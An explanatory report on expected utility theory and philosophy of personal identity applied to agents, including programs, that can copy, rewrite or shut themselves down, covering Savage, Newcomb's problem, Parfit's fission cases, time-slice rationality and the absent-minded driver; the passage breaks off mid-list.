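# Decision theory for agents that can copy, rewrite or end themselves

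## What expected utility theory assumes about the agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on them, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The standard version, expected utility theory, took its modern form in the 1940s and 1950s with people and businesses in mind, but a program has options that they lack. It can start a copy of itself, which is another running instance of the same agent with the same program and, at first, the same memories. It can carry out a self-modification, an act that changes the program or goals that will govern its later acts. It can also shut itself down permanently. This report is about what happens to the standard theory when these acts are among the options.

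### Acts, states and outcomes

Much of the vocabulary comes from Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Savage defines the world as whatever the person is concerned about, and a state as a description of the world that omits nothing relevant. A consequence, which later writers mostly call an "outcome", is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns one outcome to each state.

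Savage's example is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to have a look first, or throw it away. Three acts and two states make six outcomes, from a six-egg omelet down to no omelet and five good eggs wasted. To choose among the acts the cook needs a probability P(s) for each state s and a utility function u, which gives each outcome a numerical score. The expected utility of an act f is

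U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s,

and the rule is to take the act for which this number is highest.

The numbers come from preferences. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a theorem about lotteries with known odds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out with four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Under continuity, if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The independence axiom is the rule that a preference between A and B stays the same when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third option C. For any probability p above zero, then,

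B is at least as good as A exactly when pB + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pA + (1 − p)C.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, and an agent that violates any of them can't be described that way. Savage got a similar result without assuming known probabilities. He derived both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences, and proved independence for gambles as a theorem.

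Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theory contained the independence axiom only implicitly, because they mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace the axiom's first published statements to two 1950 papers, by Jacob Marschak and John Nash. The usual defense of the axiom is that the branches of a lottery exclude each other. A left shoe is worth more to somebody who also has the right one, but a prize that a person fails to win cannot make the prize they do win any better or worse. This defense assumes that exactly one branch comes true, which is not obvious for an agent that can copy itself.

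### What the numbers mean

An agent's preferences determine its utilities only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveler who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and the traveler's choices are the same on both.

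Savage proved that two utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when one is an affine rescaling of the other, meaning that all utilities are multiplied by a positive number and a constant is added. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a utility of zero does not mean "worth nothing". The axioms also give no basis for adding two people's utilities, since each person's scale has its own zero and unit. These limits don't matter when a single person is choosing for themselves, but they do when the number of agents depends on the choice.

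### Plans, loops and boxes

One decision often leads to another. If the rotten egg ruins the omelet, the cook still needs breakfast. Savage dealt with this by including the later choices in the act. "Break into bowl" becomes "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", so the agent makes a whole chain of choices as a single choice at the start. Savage called this principle "utterly ridiculous" if carried to extremes, because nobody can plan even a picnic that way, but kept it as the ideal for problems small enough to handle. A policy is a rule that gives an act, or probabilities over acts, for every situation the agent could face. A policy is ex ante optimal if it is the best one as judged before the problem starts.

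Computer scientists more often model an agent as making a series of choices over time. The agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent acts again. A decision point is any occasion on which one running instance of an agent chooses an act. The usual mathematical model of this loop is a Markov decision process, in which the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of that reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. ("State" here means the agent's present situation, which is narrower than Savage's full description of the world.) The notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* write a policy as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on agents that learn from reward, treats the end of a run as a state that the agent never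 leaves and in which every reward is zero.

Savage's formula also needs states over which the agent has no control. Trouble arises when the agent cannot affect a state but its act is still a clue to that state. In Newcomb's problem a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars into a closed box if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected the agent to take a second box as well, which holds a thousand dollars in plain view. Causal decision theory is the view that an act is to be judged by what it causes, and evidential decision theory the view that it is to be judged by what one should expect given that one does it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two so that the difference is easy to see. With a for the act, s for the hidden state and e for what the agent receives, the probabilities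 that go into the expected utility are

evidential: P(e|a) = Σ P(e|s,a) · P(s|a)

causal: P(e|do(a)) = Σ P(e|s,a) · P(s)

The evidential and causal formulas differ only in the last factor. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 times in 100, taking one box is worth $990,000 under the evidential formula and taking both is worth $11,000. Under the causal formula, the agent's choice doesn't affect the chance that the box is full, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more. In a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, 31.4 percent favored taking two boxes and 21.3 percent favored taking one.

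Evidential reasoning looks worse in the other case that Everitt and colleagues discuss, where a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but it is evidence of infection, so an agent that follows evidential decision theory avoids petting the kitten.

### Four assumptions about the agent

Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that work in AI and economics generally takes for granted that each agent has a well-defined identity, preferences and beliefs. For the problems in this report, it helps to divide these assumptions slightly differently, into four that are not among the axioms of expected utility theory: there is only one chooser, it lasts through the whole problem, it has the same utility function throughout, and it is not part of the world it acts on.

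The last assumption is that the agent is separate from its environment. It is built into the loop, since *Reinforcement Learning* defines the environment as everything outside the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching pixels, and nothing in the game can physically alter Alexei's brain. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is a physical part of the world she reasons about and tries to influence. She is made of the same material as the rest of that world, and it can change her. All programs are embedded in this way, though treating a chess program as separate from its environment does no harm.

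Savage's standard answer to the complaint that the scheme leaves something out was to describe things more finely. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, there are four states instead of two, because the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelet. Finer descriptions also handle a fair number of the problems discussed below, though not all of them.

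Expected utility theory can partly handle self-modification. A program can list "rewrite my goals, then do whatever the new program does" as one of its acts, and its present utility function can score the result. But Savage's single timeless choice presupposes that whoever picks the plan also carries it out. After the rewrite, another utility function governs the remaining decision points, and the new program may drop the plan. Everitt and colleagues note a similar gap for any agent inside its environment, because the environment might modify the agent's algorithm so that it takes acts other than those it planned. The two utility functions can also disagree about the rewrite itself. If a program that values only winning at chess rewrites itself to value only draws, the rewrite is a terrible mistake by its old standard but a fine decision by its new one. The old function determines the choice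 because it is in force at the time, but expected utility theory contains no argument that it is the right one to use.

Copying is a bigger problem for the theory because it breaks the assumption that there is one chooser and introduces other agents, who were only implicit in Newcomb's problem. If two copies run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, they will do the same thing, so what one does is nearly perfect evidence of what the other does, but doesn't cause it. Conitzer gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Against a player who reasons in a very similar way, an evidential reasoner cooperates and a causal reasoner defects. Agents that copy themselves would face this situation all the time.

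A copy may also not know which copy it is. This uncertainty concerns self-locating belief, which is belief about who or when one is within a world rather than about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells David Lewis's story of two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Describing the state of the world in more detail would not help, because each god already has a complete description and it does not include which god he is.

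It is also unclear how to assign probabilities to such beliefs. Conitzer illustrates this with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes the sleeper once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using drugs to erase her memory of the first awakening before the second. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give heads when she wakes. Some say 1/2, because she always knew she would be woken and has learned nothing new. Others say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the awakenings follow heads.

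One could try to keep the assumption of a single chooser by counting all the copies as one agent. Savage allowed that the "person" of the theory might be a family, a corporation or a nation. Conitzer asks whether self-driving cars that share their software and data are one agent or one per car. The axioms can apply to the group or to each member, as long as its preferences are orderly, but they do not determine where one agent ends and the next begins.

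The standard theory has always included agents that can die. Savage lists life among the things an outcome may involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses death to test the continuity axiom. Many people say they would never accept any chance of dying in return for $10, though they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. In such examples, death is an outcome that a living person ranks beforehand. But an agent that can end itself violates the assumption that the agent lasts. Savage suggested calling consequences "states of the person", and no person remains to be in such a state after an ending.

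### Stay, fork or end

Several of these difficulties arise together in the example of a program that has three options and knows exactly what each will bring. It can stay single and receive 6, fork into two copies that receive 4 each, or end. Two obvious ways to score an outcome with several copies are total weighting, which adds up their payoffs, and average weighting, which takes the mean.

| Act | Running instances | Payoff to each | Total | Average |
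|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fork | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| End | 0 | none | 0, as an empty sum | undefined (0 ÷ 0) |

Forking scores 8 under total weighting and 4 under average weighting, while staying scores 6 under both. Either weighting can serve as a utility function over whole outcomes, and an agent that maximizes its expected value will satisfy all four axioms. But the two functions rank staying and forking in opposite orders, so they are not positive affine rescalings of each other and describe agents with different preferences. Savage's method would identify the program's own function by observing what it chooses. That works for an observer watching a program whose preferences are already settled, but it doesn't help a programmer who has yet to write them or a program that is still making up its mind.

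Total weighting also depends on where the zero of the utility scale is set. Suppose the 6 and the 4 are utilities on a scale that belongs to each running instance. Subtracting 3 from every payoff would not change an ordinary agent's choice. Here, however, staying now brings 3 and forking brings 1 to each copy, a total of 2, so total weighting switches to staying. If one adds a constant c to every payoff, the totals become 6 + c for staying and 8 + 2c for forking, so forking wins only when c is greater than −2. Average weighting prefers staying whatever c is. Total weighting therefore needs a fixed zero, the payoff at which one more copy makes the outcome neither better nor worse, and the axioms don't provide one. Both weightings also assume that the copies' payoffs lie on a common scale, which seems reasonable for exact copies but is an extra assumption.

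As for ending, the zero in the table is arithmetic, and nobody has to accept it as a valuation. The lottery method can at least measure what a given program thinks. Take a program that uses total weighting, so that staying is worth 6 and forking 8, and offer it a gamble that forks it with probability p and ends it otherwise. If it finds this gamble exactly as good as staying, then

6 = 8p + (1 − p) · u(end).

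Suppose a program is indifferent between a certain outcome with utility 6 and a gamble that yields an outcome with utility 8 with probability p and otherwise ends the program. If p = 3/4, ending has utility 0. If p = 1/2, it has utility 4, and if p = 9/10, it has utility −12. All three programs are consistent, so the value of not existing has to be supplied to the theory. Sutton and Barto assign zero to the end of a run as a bookkeeping convention. This convention matters when the agent can end its own run, because adding a constant to every reward while the end stays at zero can change whether the agent prefers to end it.

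The program might care only about what happens to itself, and not about the total or the average. Staying then gives it 6. To assign a value to forking, it would have to know whether it will be one of the two copies, both, or neither.

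## Persons who divide, and whose interests a choice should serve, from 1971

Philosophers asked whether a person could be both, one or neither of two copies before anyone asked the same question about programs. In fission, one person or agent divides into two or more successors, each with an equal claim to continue it. Parfit (1971) took the main case in *Personal Identity* from the philosopher David Wiggins. A surgeon divides a man's brain and puts each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have the man's character and seem to remember his life.

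Parfit considered three possible outcomes for the man: he does not survive, he survives as one of the two resulting people, or he survives as both. People have lived on with half their brains destroyed, so the man would presumably survive if the surgeon transplanted one half and destroyed the other. It would be odd if he died because the other half was transplanted successfully too. As Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" The man also cannot be just one of the two people, because the halves are exactly alike and nothing could make him one rather than the other.

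The remaining option is that the original person is both of the later people, which conflicts with the logic of identity. *Asymmetric personal identity* (Sider 2018) calls the original person E and the later ones L1 and L2. Identity is symmetric (if a is b, then b is a) and transitive (if a is b and b is c, then a is c). So if E is both L1 and L2, L1 must be L2. But L1 and L2 are two people, who could live at opposite ends of the earth.

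One could insist that they are a single person with two bodies and a divided mind, and Parfit did not think this absurd. He imagined an exam candidate who can disconnect the two halves of his brain at will, work on a different calculation with each, and then reunite them and copy out the better result. We would naturally say that one person did both calculations. After Wiggins's operation, however, the halves never reunite and their lives grow apart, so there is little point in still calling them one person.

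Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. A man who divides has the same relation to each successor that he would have had to a sole survivor, and if there had been only one, everyone would have said that he lived. Parfit compared regarding division as death to regarding a drug that doubles a person's years of life as death. Division also adds years of life, but they run at the same time instead of one after another.

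The disagreement affects choices under risk. Suppose each half-transplant independently has a 0.7 chance of working, and the patient can order one or both. If only identity matters, and the patient does not survive a double success, ordering both gives a 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 chance of survival, compared with 0.7 for ordering one. If having any successor is as good as survival, the relevant figure for ordering both is the chance of at least one successor, which is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. It is hard to believe that a patient who wants to live should refuse the second operation. But the second calculation does not settle whether two successors are better than one, or by how much.

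Parfit also wrote that the man can plan for one successor to continue his career and the other to try something new, as long as he can tell them apart beforehand. But if he is torn between duty and desire, he cannot resolve this by giving one to each, because the successor with the duty would wake up facing the same dilemma.

### Caring less about one's later self

Identity is all-or-nothing, but most of the relations between a person now and the same person later are matters of degree. Parfit used the term "psychological connectedness" for the direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. Overlapping chains of these links make up psychological continuity. An old woman may remember nothing of her childhood and still be psychologically continuous with the child, because at each stage of her life she remembered the stage before.

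Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, argued against what he called Classical Prudence, the view that rational people do whatever is best for themselves. Its central claim is that a rational person should be equally concerned about all parts of their future. Parfit's first premise is that personal identity over time just consists in psychological continuity and connectedness, with no further fact behind them. His second is that a person can, without being irrational, give an important relation less weight where it is weaker. He concluded that people may rationally care less about the parts of their future to which they are less closely connected. This discount depends on the strength of the connection, not on time itself, so it would hardly differ between five minutes and five months from now, but it could apply to fifty years from now.

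A defender of prudence can reply that all of one's future is equally one's own. Parfit granted this but thought it trivial. In one sense, all of a person's relatives are equally relatives, and since Darwin we know that these include birds. It would still be reasonable to leave more money to one's children than to one's cousins or to birds.

Parfit argued only that caring less is permitted, and he allowed that equal concern might never be irrational either. His argument was also conditional, because he did not defend the first premise in that paper and thought that most people reject it. Anyone who accepts that premise would have to deny the second to avoid the conclusion, which is hard because we all think that a slight friendship matters less than a close one. An unwelcome consequence is that a young man who spends the money he will need in old age may not be irrational. Parfit suggested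 calling such behavior immoral instead.

All of this is consistent with the axioms of expected utility theory, because a utility function can give a person's later years any weight. But if Parfit is right, prudence does not determine what those weights should be, although it had seemed to.

### Two persons before the split

David Lewis agreed with Parfit that psychological continuity and connectedness matter, but wanted to keep the common-sense view that identity is what matters. His 1976 paper "Survival and Identity" treated a person as a largest possible collection of short-lived stages in which each stage has the relation that matters to all the others. In a case of fission, two such collections share their early stages, much as two roads may share a stretch before they part. On this account, there were already two people before the fission, so one person does not become two and the transitivity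 of identity causes no trouble.

Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), objected that Lewis's account does not make identity what matters. Suppose that C1 dies soon after the split while C2 lives for many years. C1's present stage has the relation that matters to stages in the distant future, but those stages belong to C2, and Parfit asked, "But isn't this the wrong person?"

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that before the split C1 cannot want his own survival in particular. The shared stage does the thinking for both, so it cannot wish one thing for C1 and another for C2. If they know what is coming, the closest they can get to an ordinary wish to survive is "let us survive", which may mean "let at least one of us survive" or "let all of us survive". Lewis held that the weaker wish is the relevant one, because C2 clearly gets what matters in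 survival even though the stronger wish fails for C2 as much as for C1. He illustrated this with survival insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which a clinic records a client's mind from time to time and plays the latest recording into a fresh brain if the client dies. Anyone who would be fairly content with this insurance has mainly the weaker wish.

The weaker wish works as a utility function. In the transplant example, it assigns a value of 0.91 to ordering both operations. But it assigns no value to a second survivor once there is a first, which seems too little for a person who would be glad to have both.

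Lewis's account also makes the number of people present depend on what happens later. Parfit compared it to the claim that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. This is especially awkward when the choice is whether to divide, because the number of people deciding then depends on what they decide.

### Counting people who have not yet separated

Lewis was concerned with what each person should want for themselves. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, asked what follows for everyone else, and derived some strange moral conclusions from three premises:

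- Multiple Occupancy: two or more distinct people can overlap completely for a time, as Lewis held.
- Maximising Consequentialism: one morally ought to do whatever results in the greatest wellbeing, in total or on average.
- Count the Happy People: the way to measure wellbeing is to take the welfare of each person and aggregate.

In Briggs and Nolan's main example, six people are about to share a pie. A sixth of the pie gives its eater 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so the whole pie gives 63. Equal slices seem best until one of the six mentions an appointment next week to be divided by doctors into a hundred people. If Multiple Occupancy is true, those hundred people are already at the table. If they get the whole pie, the other five lose 160 units in total, while each of the hundred gains 31, for a total gain of 3,100. The average over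 all 105 people also rises, from 32 to 60. (These averages are calculated from Briggs and Nolan's utilities. The averages they print are different but lead to the same conclusion.) The future division matters only because it determines how many people are at the table now, since everyone will have digested the pie before it happens.

The paper's name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected that consequentialism would give everything to a "utility monster", a being that gets far more good out of resources than other people do. In the paper, the monster is a person with an ordinary appetite who is scheduled to divide.

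Gradual change can have the same effect as surgery. Lewis imagined a Methuselah who lives for 969 years and whose personality changes completely every 137 years. Every 137-year stretch then counts as a separate person, and if time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many of these persons attend his 300th birthday party. Total welfare can't determine whether to serve a cake, because the guests' total may be infinite either way. Averaging gives two ordinary guests no weight among infinitely many, so a trivial pleasure for Methuselah would justify any amount of torture for them.

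In another example, a dying patient has a week to live, and a doctor can use a machine that divides people but leaves the products in chronic pain. Suppose the patient's life so far is worth 100 and the pain lowers that value by 45 for each product. Each product counts as a person whose whole life is worth 55, which makes 110 in total, so a doctor who maximizes total wellbeing must divide the patient. The doctor must then keep dividing the products as long as the total keeps rising. The case resembles Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", in which a huge population with lives barely worth living counts as better than a small and very happy one. Briggs and Nolan think their case may be worse in one respect, because every person in it would have been better off if nobody had used the machine.

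Dropping any one of the three premises blocks these results. Consequentialism is one of them, but Briggs and Nolan think giving it up is a strange response for anyone who has already accepted ordinary utility monsters. Lewis counted people who share a stage at a given time as one person at that time, which gives six people at the table. This does not help much, because a consequentialist wants to know how good the world is across all times.

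A more promising option is to drop Count the Happy People and measure the wellbeing of stages. Six stages eat the pie, so they should share it equally. This also seems to solve the machine case. The patient's past, worth 100, now counts once, and dividing the patient only adds two lots of pain, so the total falls to 10. The main problem is that a sum over stages ignores their order. Many people think a life that rises from a miserable childhood to a contented old age is better than the same life run backwards. One can reject that judgment or let the welfare of a stage depend partly on the stages connected with it.

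One can also drop Multiple Occupancy, for instance by holding that fission destroys the original person and creates new ones, or accept all three premises and their consequences. Measuring stages seems to require giving up the least, unless one is convinced that the shape of a life has value in itself.

Philosophers still disagree about how much of a problem fission is for everyday ethics. In *Divided we fall* (2014), Jacob Ross argues that nobody can accommodate fission without giving up basic intuitions. Noonan disagrees in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* (2023), defending the view that the two people who result from fission both existed before it. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), Thornley uses fission to challenge person-affecting views, on which the moral weight of a person's welfare depends on whether that person exists now or will exist whatever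 we do. These views typically imply that we need not create extra people. Thornley argues that they either face fission versions of their rivals' problems or are less about particular persons than they seemed.

### Rationality one moment at a time

Because it is so hard to say who continues whom, Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) tries to state the rules of rationality without mentioning it. Hedden treats a time-slice, a person at one moment, as the thing that can be rational or irrational. On this view, the attitudes a person ought to have at a time do not depend directly on their attitudes at other times. A person's beliefs about what they thought yesterday or will think tomorrow play the same role as their beliefs about what other people think.

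In Hedden's main case, a machine scans a woman called Pre in New York, vaporizes her, and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco, called Lefty and Righty. Hedden thinks that what Lefty should believe after learning something new depends on her evidence, and that nobody needs to find out first whether she is Pre. Under two familiar rules, what she should believe does depend on whether she is Pre.

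Conditionalization is the rule that, after learning E, your new confidence in any claim H should equal your old confidence in H given E: P₁(H) = P₀(H | E).

Reflection is the rule that, supposing you will later have confidence n in H, you should have confidence n in H now: P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n.

Both rules apply to one person at two times. If Lefty is not Pre, Conditionalization does not constrain how Lefty's beliefs should fit with Pre's. The rules could use psychological continuity instead of identity, but Hedden sees no reason why that relation should count as evidence about, say, physics.

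The rules also give bad results in cases without duplicates. In a story by Arntzenius, a fair coin decides whether a traveler goes to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. Guardians at the entrance replace any memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains. A traveler who goes by the mountains is certain of it on the way. Once inside, she would have the same apparent memory whichever way she had come, so her confidence should fall to 1/2. But she has learned nothing new, so Conditionalization leaves her certain. It has the same problem with someone who forgets what she had for breakfast. Reflection fails for someone who expects to get drunk tonight and then feel sure she can drive home safely. Its defenders can make exceptions for future irrationality and lost evidence. Hedden replies that what remains is just one instance of a broader rule to defer to anyone who is rational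 and has more evidence.

The best-known argument for both rules is that breaking them exposes a person to a sure loss. Suppose you give E a probability of 0.5, and H a probability of 0.75 if E is true, but will give H only 0.65 once you learn E. A bookie offers Bets 1 and 2 now, and Bet 3 later if E turns out to be true.

| | E and H | E, not H | not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
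| Bet 2 | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3 | −$35 | +$65 | no bet |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet looks exactly fair when it is offered, and an extra cent makes it attractive, yet together the bets lose you about $5 whatever happens. Hedden answers that this is a prisoner's dilemma between two slices. Each prefers to accept its bets whatever the other does, but both would do better if both refused. Nobody concludes that two prisoners must be irrational because they end up badly, so drawing that conclusion about two slices of one person assumes that slices are special. This reply blocks the argument but doesn't show that the loss is harmless.

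Hedden also holds that a slice can choose only what to decide now, and not a sequence of acts, because carrying out a sequence takes the cooperation of later slices. Leonard Savage treated the omelet maker's plan to break the egg into the bowl, and have toast in case of disaster, as a single act, but on Hedden's view it is not one.

Without rules that hold over time, it is less clear what is wrong with a physicist who changes his favorite theory of quantum mechanics several times a day for no reason. Hedden answers that any body of evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. Someone who is always in that state will keep the same beliefs while the evidence stays the same, and will follow Conditionalization whenever evidence only accumulates. The claim that only one state is rational is a strong assumption, and Hedden offers only preliminary arguments for it. People who think the same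 evidence can support several opinions still need a rule against switching between them.

The objection is harder to meet for desires. A review of Hedden's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a student, "Capricious Carrie", who wants a degree but keeps changing her mind about her subject. On any given day, her choice of subject fits her wish for a degree, so each slice seems rational, yet she never graduates. Someone who believes in norms that hold over time can fault Carrie for not keeping any aim long enough to reach her own goal. Hedden's answer about the physicist does not help here, because he accepts that no single set of preferences is the rational one. The reviewer suggests that Carrie may lack decisiveness rather than rationality. That reply is possible, but it excludes from the theory much of what people want a theory of choice to cover.

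Removing identity over time still leaves open what counts as one agent at a single time. This matters because it is irrational for one agent to believe both P and not-P, but two agents may disagree. Hedden (2019), in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, considers cases where it is unclear whether there is one agent or several. Parfit's exam candidate, halfway through two calculations, looks like such a case. Hedden rejects the criteria he examines and proposes that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought. Which of them we should consider depends on our purposes in judging rationality. That may be good enough for judging beliefs, but anyone who adds up welfare agent by agent would face the problem of the pie again.

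### How much a slice should care

Time-slice rationality makes one part of the forking problem easier. Suppose a program can stay single and receive 6, or fork into two copies that receive 4 each. It no longer has to work out which copy it will be, because the slice that chooses needs only preferences about what happens to its successors. Let w be how much that slice cares about each copy, relative to how much it would care about a single continuation. Staying is worth 6 and forking is worth 4w + 4w = 8w, so the program should fork if w is greater than 3/4. Setting w to 1 gives the same result as total weighting, and setting it to 1/2 gives the same result as average weighting.

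But the theory does not determine w. Hedden writes that any concern we ought to have for our future selves should show up in our present preferences, and he leaves the constraints on rational preferences to later work. Parfit's claim that each successor is as good as a sole survivor suggests a w of 1, though it does not strictly imply that two successors are worth twice as much as one. Lewis's weaker wish does not fit the formula, because under it a second copy adds no value.

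Later writers disagree even more widely. Heidi Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, accepts that identity may not matter but holds that a single line of existence does, so fission fails to preserve what matters. Merricks (2022), in *Self and Identity*, explains what matters in terms of whether it is appropriate to anticipate a future person's experiences and to have self-interested concern about them. This leaves open how much concern two successors should get. Ehring (2021), in *What Matters in Survival*, argues that no relation to a future individual gives anyone a basic reason for such concern. A slice with w = 0.6 will stay single and one with w = 0.9 will fork, and both satisfy every requirement of time-slice rationality.

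## The absent-minded driver: a choice that changes how many choices are faced, from 1997

Someone who forgets may not know which of their own choices they are making, much as someone about to divide may not know which successor they will be. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagined a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway takes him home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he drives past both, he can't turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this before he sets out.

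Without a way to randomize, the driver has two policies. Always exiting takes him off at the first exit, for a payoff of 0, and always continuing takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. Neither gets him home. But suppose he continues with probability p at each exit. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

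Using a fair coin to decide whether to continue gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The slope of V is 4 − 6p, so V peaks at p = 2/3, with a value of 4/3. The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3.

The driver has to randomize separately at each exit. A single coin toss at the bar would only choose between always exiting and always continuing, so its expected payoff could never exceed 1. In most decision problems, an expected utility maximizer gains nothing by randomizing. Piccione and Rubinstein reproduce a 1957 proof by Isbell that this holds whenever there is no absentmindedness, their term for being unable to tell apart two decision points on the same path. Absentmindedness is a form of imperfect recall, in which an agent lacks information it had at an earlier decision point.

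The driver's problem is the simplest example of a choice that affects how many choices the agent faces. He always faces the first exit and faces the second with probability p, so the expected number of decision points is 1 + p. These decision points could also belong to different instances of an AI agent. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that people may run the same agent many times, in the world or in simulation, and that one instance will generally not know what another knew.

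The driver's belief about where he is also depends on his policy. If he continues with probability p at each exit, then over many trips he makes 1/(1 + p) of his decisions at the first exit. This share is 1 if he always exits, 3/5 if p = 2/3, and 1/2 if he always continues. Savage's formula does not fit this case, because the probability of the state "I am at the first exit" changes with the policy he is considering.

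### Second thoughts at the exit

Suppose the driver can't randomize and has decided at the bar always to continue. When he comes to an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and continuing is worth only 1, so he wants to change his plan. Yet his preferences are the same, and he has learned nothing, because he already knew he would reach an exit. If he does decide to exit, he should infer that he would have exited earlier too, so he must be at the first exit, where he should continue.

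Randomizing does not remove the problem. Let the driver arrive with the plan p = 2/3 and consider a new probability q for the rest of the trip. With probability 3/5 the whole problem is still ahead of him, and with probability 2/5 only the second exit is, so he expects

(3/5)(4q − 3q²) + (2/5)(4 − 3q).

Keeping q at 2/3 gives 8/5, but q = 1/3 gives 9/5. A driver who followed this reasoning would do so at the first exit, and his real expected payoff would fall to V(1/3) = 1. A new plan also changes his beliefs, which changes the best q again. The only plan he would not revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

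Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two principles. One is that a person with no new information and no new desires has no reason to revisit an optimal plan. The other is that a person should maximize expected payoff at every moment, given their beliefs.

There is "no paradox or inconsistency", replied Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*. In their view, a driver at one exit can determine only what he does there. He will reason the same way at the other exit, but he cannot set his act there from here, and he can coordinate the two only before he leaves. He should therefore hold the other exit at p = 2/3 and compare the two acts available now:

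- Exiting pays 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so it is worth (3/5)(0) + (2/5)(4) = 8/5.
- Continuing from the first exit leads to the second, which is worth (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(4) = 2. Continuing from the second pays 1. Together this is worth (3/5)(2) + (2/5)(1) = 8/5.

Since the acts are equally good, he has no reason to depart from his plan. This is true of no other plan, because the advantage of continuing over exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is positive when p is below 2/3 and negative when p is above it.

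In a second paper, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accepted this as one reasonable reading, but not the only one. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to treat a change of act as a one-time event, with no bearing on what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also thought the paradox was strongest when the driver cannot randomize. Aumann, Hart and Perry's method then gives him no plan he can keep to. If he plans to continue, he gains by exiting once (2 instead of 1), and if he plans to exit, he gains by continuing once (4 instead of 0).

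Piccione and Rubinstein's last variant involves self-modification. A program computes the rational policy at each exit, and the driver can either follow its answer or replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability. If the program's answer is to continue with probability 2/3, replacing it with a program that continues with probability 1/3 looks like an improvement, by the same calculation that gave 9/5 against 8/5. They concluded that the standard model of such problems does not specify which acts the driver controls. Aumann, Hart and Perry have the stronger argument if he controls only his present act, but the payoffs don't establish that assumption.

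### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

Later work made both sides of this disagreement precise. The question of what an act at one exit says about the other exit divides causal from evidential decision theory. The question of what the driver should believe about his location is the Sleeping Beauty problem, with his own choice in place of the coin that determines whether there is a second awakening. "Thirders" give heads a probability of 1/3 when Beauty wakes, and "halfers" give it 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues set out a general rule for each camp:

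- Generalized thirding counts visits. The probability of being at a particular decision point is the chance of reaching it, divided by the expected number of visits to all the decision points that look like it.
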